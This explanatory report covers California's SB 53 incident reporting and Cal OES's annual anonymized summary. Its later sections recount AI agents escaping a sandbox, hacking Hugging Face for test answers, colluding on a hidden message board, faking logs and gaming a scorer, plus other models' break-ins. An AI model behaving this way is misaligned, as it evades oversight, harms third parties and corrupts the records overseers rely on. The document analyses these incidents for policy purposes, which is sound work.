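# California's annual anonymized summaries of critical safety incidents in frontier AI

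## SB 53 and the incident reports that developers send to the state

A California law known as SB 53 requires the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to produce an anonymized, aggregated annual summary of the critical safety incidents in frontier AI that it has reviewed. The requirement starts on January 1, 2027, and no summary had appeared by December 6, 2026.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, with an effective date of January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It is one of only a few state bills that have dealt with potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as the first of them to become law. The law relies on disclosure, requiring the largest companies to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit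 catastrophic risks, as well as a report with each new model. It defines catastrophic risks as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying more than $1 billion in property, in a single incident. The law also protects employees who raise concerns and requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, which bases its annual summary on those reports.

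### Which developers the law covers

The law classifies developers by the computing power used to train their models and then by revenue. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These definitions appear in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis dated September 11, 2025.

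Every frontier developer must report incidents, whatever its revenue. A startup with almost no income that has trained one sufficiently large model must report the same events as Google. Only large frontier developers, those above the revenue line, must also write a framework and send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own models inside the company. They send these risk summaries every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The risk summaries are separate from incident reports, and the state's annual incident summary does not have to cover them. Smaller developers must publish a much shorter document for each new model, with basics such as its release date and intended uses. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said in a hearing that CalMatters transcribed that companies below the revenue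 line still have to disclose "basic high level safety details."

There appears to be no authoritative public count of the companies this covers. The law sets thresholds and leaves companies to determine whether they meet them, and Cal OES's reporting page lists no companies. When Newsom signed the bill, Fortune (2025) named OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that would have to comply. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, wrote that the thresholds captured only three models, from developers "like OpenAI and xAI." That figure may be unreliable, because the same account describes a $10 million maximum penalty and a provision letting the Attorney General redefine who is covered, both of which the Legislature had removed before passage.

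Together the two accounts list five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Five is a reasonable working figure but not an official one. It could be too low, since both accounts are old for this industry and a developer with little revenue could cross the computing threshold without much notice. It could also be too high, since companies do not routinely publish how much computing power a training run used, and one of the five may not have crossed the threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting the law into practice, still listed the question of which companies such policies should cover among the choices facing California in November 2026.

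The set of companies covered by the annual summary may also change from one year to the next if the Legislature updates the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Starting on January 1, 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions.

### From discovery to filing

Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident involving one of its models to report it to Cal OES. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents, and three of them require actual harm. Because the 15 days run from discovery, a company that learns in March of an incident from the previous autumn can still file on time, and the state will then receive the report in the calendar year after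 the incident.

If the company discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has only 24 hours to disclose the incident to an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The appropriate authority depends on the nature of the incident and need not be Cal OES. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the example of a developer detecting that its model had helped someone build a bioweapon. The committee explained that the developer would still have its 15 days to file with Cal OES after alerting the authorities.

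Cal OES takes the filings through a secure online portal. The portal's page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, is listed under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which Cal OES oversees. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal, and large frontier developers use it to submit their internal-use assessments. AI is a small part of the office's work. The Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) describes Cal OES as the state's leadership hub during major emergencies and disasters. The governor's 2026-27 budget proposed $3 billion and 1,914 positions for the office, with most of the money going to grants and disaster funding.

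The law requires the reporting mechanism to include four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

The list leaves out which model was involved, how many people were hurt, what caused the incident and what the company did about it. Cal OES can presumably ask for more, since the law only sets out what the mechanism must include. If it doesn't, it will have to write the annual summary from a few lines of text per incident, plus anything it learns in its own review. The second item also means that the developer decides whether an event meets the legal definition before Cal OES sees anything.

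A report written within 15 days will often rest on an unfinished investigation, so the law lets a developer file an amended report if it learns more, but does not require one. The law also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the frontier threshold. Cal OES must review every report from a frontier developer, but can choose whether to review reports from the public. A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law's penalty section does not cover them.

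Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will comply with the federal rule instead, and that rule does not have to require any report to California. If Cal OES ever makes such a designation, the state could fail to learn of incidents that it would otherwise have counted.

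### Who may read an incident report

SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, which gives people a right to request records that state agencies hold. Journalists and researchers therefore have no right under that act to get the reports from Cal OES. The exemption also covers internal-use assessments and employees' whistleblower reports under SB 53.

Cal OES must also restrict "any reports related to internal use of frontier models" to staff with a specific need to know. The phrase appears in a passage about the assessments that large frontier developers submit, but it is broad enough that Cal OES could apply it to incident reports that involve internal use.

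Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity. Sharing is discretionary, and the law sets no schedule for it. The list of recipients does not include other AI developers, so a company whose models might fail in the same way has no guarantee of learning about an incident from the state.

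The annual summary is the only regular product of the incident-reporting system that outsiders may see. A company can also publicize its own incident, and a legislator who receives a report might discuss it, but neither happens on a schedule.

### How the summary entered the bill

SB 53 grew out of Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a much broader bill by Wiener that would have required safety protocols, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Newsom then commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025 and based its advice on the principle of "trust but verify."

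One of its recommendations was a reporting system for harmful events, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The working group drew on other fields, where governments collect reports of medical complications, equipment malfunctions and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). It argued that combining such reports helps regulators and companies learn from them and narrows the gap between what industry and government know. According to Newsom's signing announcement (Governor of California, 2025), the law builds on the report's recommendations.

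Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53*, a page in a database of AI legislation. The bill became a transparency measure in July, when *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments based on the working group's advice. That version would have required developers to send their incident reports to the Attorney General, but it did not include an annual summary.

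In *SB 53* (2025), its first analysis of the bill, dated July 16, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that only the Attorney General would have access to the incident reports. Other officials who were in a position to respond might therefore not learn of significant risks. Wiener agreed to an amendment requiring the Attorney General to publish an anonymized and aggregated summary every year.

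The same round of amendments added the 24-hour rule. The committee had compared SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline with the 72-hour deadline in New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill then awaiting the governor's decision. It had also asked whether the Attorney General was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat. At a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Wiener presented the resulting two-step process, in which developers notify the authorities within 24 hours and the Attorney General within 15 days.

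An intermediate version of the bill, summarized in a California Legislature analysis, already had the $500 million revenue threshold but still sent reports to the Attorney General. Late in the process, the September 5 version replaced the Attorney General with Cal OES, and its reporting provisions match the law now in force. The table compares the main stages.

| | July 8 bill | July 16 committee amendments | September 5 version |
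|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General | Attorney General | Cal OES |
| Who must report | Developers above 10^26 operations | The same, if annual revenue exceeds $100 million | Frontier developers of any revenue |
| Required items | Three | Three | Four, with internal use added |
| Annual summary | None | By the Attorney General, on incidents, employee reports and audits | By Cal OES, on incidents only |

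The September version also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. The final law requires more companies to report than the July amendments would have, but it covers fewer kinds of events.

The summary clause changed less than the rest of the bill. The starting date, the words "anonymized and aggregated information" and the ban on revealing trade secrets or endangering security all carried over from July, but who writes the summary and what it covers both changed. Audit summaries disappeared because the Legislature dropped the audits. Employee reports moved to a separate annual report written by the Attorney General. The committee's September analysis describes a single Cal OES summary of both incident and whistleblower reports in its commentary, but separates the two in its list of the bill's provisions. The enacted text follows the list, so Cal OES has to summarize only critical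 safety incidents.

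## What the annual summary must contain and when the first is due

SB 53 sets out the requirements for the annual summary in the three paragraphs of section 22757.13(g). In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, the first paragraph requires Cal OES to produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed "since the preceding report." The second lists what the report must omit, and the third requires Cal OES to send the report to the Legislature and the Governor.

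### What the summary has to contain

SB 53 does not define "anonymized" or "aggregated," so Cal OES has to decide what both words mean.

Anonymizing presumably means at least removing the developer's name. An incident report could also identify a model, an injured person or the member of the public who filed it, and the clause does not specify whose identity Cal OES must protect or how thoroughly. Cal OES could simply delete the names, or it could also check whether a reader could still guess the company, which may be possible when only about five companies report.

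Aggregating means combining information from several cases, for example into a total. On a strict reading, Cal OES could not describe any single incident, even without names. On a looser reading, it could publish totals and add a few lines about each incident. The clause has no rule for a year with only one incident, when there is nothing to combine.

Everything else about the content is up to Cal OES. The clause prescribes no table, list of categories or minimum level of detail, and it does not require causes, conclusions or recommendations. The Legislature has been more specific about other reports. The next section of the same law, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, requires the Department of Technology to make recommendations about the law's definitions and lists five things the department must consider. Cal OES's reports on disasters must review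 the emergency response and the recovery, and must include conclusions and recommendations, according to the California Assembly's bill analysis *AB 2475* (2026).

The summary covers incidents that Cal OES has "reviewed," so an incident that a company reports in December and Cal OES reviews in January belongs in the later summary.

There is little official guidance on any of these points. In May 2026, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page described what people can submit through the reporting portal but did not mention the annual summary. In September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) called for recommendations on which incidents companies should have to report, but it did not mention the summary either.

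### When the first summary is due

The clause gives the date as "Beginning January 1, 2027, and annually thereafter." This could mean that the first summary is due on that day, or that the duty only starts then and Cal OES could comply by producing the summary at some point during 2027.

The state's register of agency reports uses the earlier date. The Legislative Data Center maintains the register, according to the California Legislature's *Record of State and Local Agency Reports* (2023). The entry for the summary, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists due dates of January 1, 2027, and every January 1 after that through 2038, but gives no end date for the requirement. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, also wrote that Cal OES must begin issuing the reports by January 1, 2027.

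The law's wording better supports the looser reading. The Department of Technology must act "on or before January 1, 2027," while the duties of Cal OES and the Attorney General apply "beginning" on that date. Lawyers usually presume that different words in the same law have different meanings. If the Legislature had wanted the summary by January 1, it could have written "on or before" again.

The September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection may show a trace of this choice. It describes the department's duty as "beginning On or before January 1, 2027," as if someone had replaced one phrase with the other and left a word behind. If so, the drafters tightened the department's deadline and left the one for Cal OES alone, but the slip could also have been a typing error.

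The register is weak evidence against the looser reading. Its entry for the Department of Technology, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives the same due date, so it does not distinguish between the two phrases. The Cal OES entry also lists only the Legislature as a recipient, although the law names the Governor too. Whoever filled in the entry probably copied the date from the law without considering what "beginning" means.

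The looser reading is also more practical. January 1, 2027 is a state holiday, and a summary finished by then would have to leave out at least the last days of 2026. A few more months would let Cal OES cover the whole year. A summary published in spring 2027 would be late according to the register but arguably on time under the law. If none appeared by the end of 2027, Cal OES would have missed the deadline on either reading, though the clause sets no penalty for that.

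The first summary also has no "preceding report" to count from. It would make sense for it to cover everything Cal OES has reviewed since the law took effect on January 1, 2026, because the office had no incident reports under the law before then.

Each later summary will cover the time since the previous report, which may not match a calendar year. If the first came out on March 1, 2027 and the second on January 1, 2028, they would cover 14 months and 10 months, so readers would have to account for the difference when comparing totals. The clause doesn't specify whether a period ends when Cal OES stops collecting data or when it sends the report. An incident reviewed between those two dates could be left out of both summaries unless Cal OES states a cut-off date and starts the next period from it.

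### Cal OES's record with other deadlines

Cal OES has a poor record with another report the law requires. Since 1993 it has had to write an after-action report on each declared disaster, reviewing what went well and what went badly. The current deadline is 180 days. In *Why California is years late on mandated disaster reports*, a March 2026 article for the news outlet LAist, Margolis found that Cal OES had completed only six of these reports since 2017, out of more than 100 required. Another eighteen were in progress, and Cal OES was still writing its report on the 2017 fire season.

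The delays go back much further. Margolis recounts that the state auditor found in 2019 that Cal OES had completed eight reports for 65 emergencies proclaimed between 2014 and 2018. A project manager had told the office's director that the office had never finished a report on time. Mark Ghilarducci, the director at the time, blamed a staff shortage, since the people who write the reports also work on the disasters.

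The auditor argued that the delays could have serious consequences. During two of the 2017 fires, officials sent evacuation messages only in English, though many residents did not speak it well. Butte County made the same mistake a year later in the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. A timely report on the 2017 fires might have led the county to change its plans.

Unlike its critics, Cal OES starts counting the 180 days when a disaster declaration ends, according to the California Assembly analysis. Some declarations stay open for more than a decade, often for valid reasons such as a long recovery or eligibility for funding. The current law does leave room for interpretation, according to the analysis, which lists 52 open declarations and 23 unfinished reports in the spring of 2026. The bill it describes would require a report on the emergency response within 180 days of the declaration itself.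 The Assembly's appropriations committee estimated that the bill's requirements would take eight more staff and about $2.2 million a year.

In its statement to LAist, Cal OES said that completion times vary "to ensure completeness and meaningful analysis."

This record is only a rough guide to the AI summary. After-action reports depend on information from many local agencies, some of which send it late or not at all. For the AI summary, Cal OES can use incident reports it already has, and there may be very few of them. Cal OES also produces other recurring reports. Its *Reports to the Legislature* page lists reports on earthquake early warning and on cybersecurity in local education agencies under both 2024 and 2025, though it does not show whether they were on time. Cal OES also has some expertise in the AI summary's subject, since Michael Chen, who wrote *Trust but Verify* with Ziosi and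 others, now works there.

When Cal OES faced an ambiguous deadline, it chose the reading that gave it more time. It could do the same with the summary, which is required "beginning January 1, 2027."

### Whether the public will see the summary

Subdivision (g) requires Cal OES to "transmit" the summary and does not use the word "publish." The July 2025 amendments had directed the Attorney General to "publish" it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Read alone, the final wording might suggest that the Legislature decided to keep the summary within government.

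A second law also applies, because the summary must go to the Legislature "pursuant to Section 9795." SB 53 does not specify the code here, but the matching provision for the Attorney General's report names the Government Code.

*Government Code section 9795* sets out how state agencies deliver reports to the Legislature. Cal OES must file the report electronically with the secretary or clerk of each house and with the Legislative Counsel, the Legislature's lawyer. Cal OES must also include an overview of no more than one page and send it to every member. Members receive the full report only if they ask for it. Each house records the report's arrival in its journal.

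Section 9795 also requires a state agency to post the report on its website and provide a phone number for ordering a paper copy. The public should therefore be able to read the annual summary, even though SB 53 does not say so directly. The Legislative Counsel's digest of *SB 259* (2023) describes existing law as requiring agencies to post the reports they owe to members of either house. The Legislative Counsel must also keep a public list of these reports. Under Government Code section 10242.5, the Counsel's website carries the links that agencies supply.

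If Cal OES sent the summary to the Legislature but failed to post it, anyone could request a copy under the California Public Records Act. SB 53's exemption for incident reports does not cover the annual summary. Cal OES might withhold parts of it under another exemption, but that would be hard to justify because it would already have had to remove sensitive information.

Neither the posting rule nor SB 53 requires Cal OES to publish the data behind the summary. A bill (California Legislature, 2019) would have required agencies to post the underlying data in machine-readable form, as far as disclosure laws allowed, but section 9795 now has no such requirement. Outside researchers will have to rely on the figures Cal OES chooses to publish.

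The summary will most likely appear on the Cal OES page for legislative reports, which already has reports from the cybersecurity center that runs the AI portal. The page listed no AI incident summary in August 2026. Readers can also check the state's register, because each entry has space for a filing date and a link.

### What Cal OES must leave out

The second paragraph of subdivision (g) bans five kinds of information from the summary. The law gives no examples, but these would probably qualify:

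- Trade secrets of a frontier developer: a description of an unreleased training method that contributed to an incident.
- Cybersecurity of a frontier developer: an unpatched flaw through which an intruder reached a model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.
- Public safety: the prompts that led a model to give working instructions for a biological weapon.
- National security: details that would tell a foreign government which of its intrusions US agencies had detected.
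- Information that another federal or state law prohibits: an injured person's medical records, where a privacy law protects them.

A summary made up mostly of totals would rarely need such details, so a narrow reading of the ban would cost readers little.

A broad reading could leave almost nothing in the summary. Suppose Cal OES had reviewed three incidents, including one in which a model deceived its developer during internal use. Cal OES could leave out the internal use because it hints at an unreleased product, and the deception because attackers could learn from it that some company's monitoring failed. It could drop the month because a reader might connect it with a known security breach. With so few developers, it might also omit the total for fear of revealing something about one company's defenses. The summary would then state only that Cal OES had reviewed some incidents.

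The wording of the law favors a narrower approach. The ban covers information that "would compromise" one of the protected interests, not information that only might. The drafters could have used broader language, as they did in the same section's rule on sharing individual incident reports, which tells officials to "strongly consider any risks." A developer's reputation is also not one of the protected interests, so although anonymity gives a company some protection from embarrassment, embarrassment alone is no reason to leave out an incident.

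The law's findings, which AGORA reproduces, say that the Legislature intended "to create more transparency." The Cal OES page on the law describes mandatory reporting as a way to give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. A nearly empty summary would do little for either aim.

Cal OES still has a strong incentive to be cautious, because publishing too much would break the law and publishing very little probably would not. Where the ban applies, it is absolute, so officials cannot publish a trade secret even if the public would benefit from knowing it.

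Cal OES also does not have to disclose that it has left something out. Companies face a stricter rule when they redact the safety documents that SB 53 makes them publish. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Without a similar note from Cal OES, readers could not tell whether a summary was short because there was little to report or because Cal OES had omitted a lot. Cal OES could solve this by voluntarily stating which of the five grounds for omission it had used.

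### The shortest summary that would comply, and a fuller one

The shortest summary might be one sentence, such as "Cal OES reviewed two critical safety incidents in 2026." This is anonymized and aggregated information about incidents, and the clause does not clearly require more. Even a report this short would need the one-page overview that section 9795 requires.

If Cal OES had reviewed no incidents, it would presumably still have to produce a report, and the first summary may well have a count of zero. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The state said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), so the summary may omit one of the year's best-known AI incidents.

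A fuller summary could give the exact period covered and the number of reports received and incidents reviewed. It could show how many incidents fell into each legal category, how many involved internal use and how many people were hurt. Cal OES could also describe common causes and how companies responded, and recommend changes. Subdivision (g) permits all of this as long as Cal OES respects the exclusions and keeps the information anonymized and aggregated.

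Much of the information for the summary should be available from the four items that every incident report must include. Information about causes and remedies is less certain to be available, since Cal OES may have to ask for it separately, but it would be the most useful part for other developers. A bare count of incidents would not help them prevent the same failures in their own models.

### The Attorney General's parallel report

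SB 53 requires a second yearly report on almost identical terms. Under section 22757.14, the Attorney General must produce anonymized and aggregated information about the employee disclosures the office has reviewed. This report is also required "beginning January 1, 2027," and goes to the Legislature under section 9795 and to the Governor. The Attorney General's entry in the state register, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists both recipients and a due date of January 1, 2027.

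The report covers disclosures by employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 53 protects them if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's disclosure rules. The Attorney General must omit the same kinds of information as Cal OES, plus anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality.

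The two reports might count the same incident if an employee tells the Attorney General about it and the company also reports it to Cal OES. If the company never reported it, the annual summary would omit it. Readers would have no reliable way to match the entries, so adding the two totals could count some incidents twice.

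## Which incidents enter the count

The annual summary includes only events that meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident and that Cal OES has reviewed. The definition probably excludes far more events than the review does. In 2026, AI models from several companies broke into other organizations' computer systems during testing, and a Cal OES official told lawmakers that the public knew of these cases only because the companies chose to disclose them.

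### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, lists four kinds of event, any one of which qualifies as a critical safety incident.

| Event | Harm that must have occurred |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration (copying out) of a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury |
| Materialization of a catastrophic risk | Harm resulting from that risk |
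| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None |

Deception counts only if it also "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" and does not take place during an evaluation meant to provoke it.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Property can be intangible, so destroyed data could count toward the billion. All the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

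- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

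These definitions exclude some very serious events. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft unless it killed or injured someone. If a terrorist used a model's advice to kill 20 people with a chemical weapon, the attack would not count, because the death toll would be too low for a catastrophic risk and the model would have stayed under its user's control. A model that escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million worth of property without injuring anyone would also fall outside the definitions.

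Loss of control becomes reportable if it causes a single bodily injury, even a minor one. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said that loss of control would have to threaten 50 people or a billion dollars in damage to be reportable (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Those figures come from the definition of catastrophic risk.

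SB 53 does not define "loss of control." At the same hearing, John Lindsay of OpenAI said that the term has technical and legal meanings, and that his company considers whether a model was pursuing its assigned objective and whether humans could contain it. Under that approach, a company might argue that an agent was never out of control if it broke the rules to complete its assigned task.

The harm requirement also fits poorly with the rest of the law. The Legislature wrote in its findings that reporting should inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks," but a developer usually has nothing to report until someone has been hurt. A legislative committee illustrated the law's 24-hour rule with a model that had helped someone build a bioweapon. Under the final definition, that would probably not be a critical safety incident until someone used the weapon.

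### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in is a good test of the definition because it was alarming and well documented, but physically harmless. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written shortly after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty under the law to report it.

OpenAI had been using a set of test problems called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The test used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking and had confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out, then broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers, though nobody had told them to do either.

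Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The break-in caused no physical injury, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited. It therefore falls outside the three kinds of incident that require harm, even if OpenAI did lose control of its models. OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if it met every part of the definition of deception.

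#### Did the models deceive OpenAI?

The unreleased model could qualify as a frontier model because the definition depends on training computation and does not require a release. In July, it was harder to judge whether the agents had deceived anyone. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have, because they had tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers. But the agents might also have been using every available means to solve the problems, and public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide their actions.

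More evidence came out on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reported on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents also spent days trying to trick the test's scoring program, including by tampering with logs.

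Some of the tampering evidently worked. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reported that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a blog post by the company noze, cites METR's figure that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fakes.

These findings make deception much easier to establish, because a false record of what an agent did is a deceptive technique on almost any reading, and OpenAI was running the systems that received it.

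The law also requires that the deception serve "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of the developer, and OpenAI could reasonably argue that it did not. The agents got past OpenAI's network controls by exploiting a software flaw, which is not obviously deception. They faked logs mainly to fool a scoring program, which measures performance and is arguably neither a control nor a form of monitoring. On this view, the agents deceived OpenAI and subverted its controls, but did not use the deception to subvert the controls.

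The defense is weaker if OpenAI also relied on the logs to see what its agents were doing, because faking them would then have undermined its monitoring, whatever else the agents were trying to achieve. The words "to subvert" suggest that an attempt is enough, so it may not matter whether the logs misled anyone at OpenAI. The investigation was not designed to determine whether they did. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were.

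#### Does the evaluation exception apply?

Some press accounts suggest that anything a model does during an evaluation is exempt. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running, and Mission Local describes reportable incidents as those outside an evaluation.

The exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior," meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring. ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. Arnold and Llerena concluded that it did not appear to have been designed to elicit the deceptive behavior, or with an attack on a real company in mind, so the exception arguably does not apply.

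KQED describes an experiment that comes closer to the exception. An early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, escaped from an isolated system and sent a message after a researcher had dared it to. If the model had deceived Anthropic's monitoring in order to escape, the company could plausibly have said that the test was meant to elicit such behavior. It would have been harder to say the same about the model's next step, building a way to reach the wider internet.

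OpenAI could argue that a hacking test with the safety filters off invites a model to get around any obstacle, including the company's own controls. But that reading would exempt much of what happens before release, when developers often run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards. The Legislature seems to have expected incidents at that stage, because it requires incident reports to state whether the incident involved internal use.

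#### Did the break-in show a materially greater catastrophic risk?

Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet. The break-in caused limited financial damage and no injuries, so they saw it as far from the mass casualties or enormous losses that the law describes. Better hacking ability can make a model more dangerous, but so can most improvements in AI.

There is a reasonable argument for counting this incident, because the definition of catastrophic risk lists an unsupervised cyberattack and a model's evasion of its developer's control, and both occurred here. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI said it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If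 hundreds of agents can coordinate an attack for days without their developer noticing, they might do far more damage to a hospital network or a power company.

The faked logs slightly strengthen this argument, because a developer that cannot trust its records will take longer to notice and stop an attack. But the logs do not show that a catastrophic attack was likely. Lindsay told the hearing that the break-in required an unusual combination of conditions, including a highly persistent internal model and reduced safeguards, and that normal use of OpenAI's products was different.

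The law also does not say what "increased" is measured against. Cal OES could compare the model with earlier models, or compare what the developer knew about the danger before and after the incident. The break-in would be easier to count under the second comparison, because it surprised almost everyone.

METR's findings make the case for reporting the break-in considerably stronger than it looked in July, but a state official could still reasonably exclude the incident because the catastrophic-risk condition is so demanding.

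### The state's position

Jonathan Snow, the deputy director in charge of Cal OES's homeland security division, testified at the August 10 hearing that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53. He did not say which part of the definition the incident failed to meet. He also said that the public had learned of the recent break-ins through "voluntary public disclosure, not a reporting obligation."

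Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its findings and before OpenAI had finished its own investigation. Lindsay told the same hearing that he could not yet definitively classify the incident under the law. Snow's answer was therefore an early judgment based on incomplete public evidence, although Cal OES may have had information from OpenAI that others lacked.

Cal OES took a similar position after the findings came out. On September 9, Mission Local quoted a spokesperson as saying that the law was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company." That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident didn't qualify or address the faked logs. Cal OES does not appear to have published an analysis that goes through the definition as Arnold and Llerena did.

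If Cal OES changed its position, OpenAI might have to file a report, and the incident could then enter a later summary. The Attorney General's lawsuit won't necessarily settle whether the break-in was a critical safety incident. Its caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and a court could decide claims under those laws without ruling on that question.

### Break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models

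Anthropic's break-ins are easier to classify. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered real organizations' systems. Kyla Guru of Anthropic said at the hearing that the models had not escaped from a sandbox. An outside company running the tests had mistakenly left the internet connection open, while Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. The organizations had names very similar to those of the tests' fictional targets.

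Guru reported no injuries, and her account contains little sign of deception. She said the models had noticed their internet access but believed they were still inside the test exercise. If that is right, they made a mistake and did not deceive Anthropic, so the incidents do not meet the definition, regardless of the evaluation exception or the level of catastrophic risk.

Guru said that at least one of the models was not a frontier model, so its actions would not have been reportable even if it had deceived Anthropic. She suggested that lawmakers might need to reconsider the computing threshold because less capable models were also doing dangerous things.

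Less is publicly known about Meta's case. Snow included Meta among the companies whose systems had gained unauthorized access to real businesses, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that neither Meta's incident nor Anthropic's triggered the law. That conclusion is straightforward unless Meta's model injured someone or deceived Meta itself. Hacking another company does not count as deceiving the developer, even if the attack relies on deception.

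The same reasoning probably applies to an earlier OpenAI incident. Mission Local, citing Reuters, describes a previously undisclosed case from May in which the company's agents hijacked a German website, and reports that SB 53 did not cover that case either.

### Is the threshold too narrow?

A high threshold keeps the number of reports manageable. According to Xinhua's account of the Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of autonomous agents during testing more than 80 times. Research by METR, which Arnold and Llerena cite, found that models also routinely cheat on difficult tests. If every such event were reportable, Cal OES could spend its time sorting through minor failures and miss a serious one. Even a single incident can take a lot of work to understand. Lindsay said that outside experts were helping OpenAI go through billions of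 agent actions.

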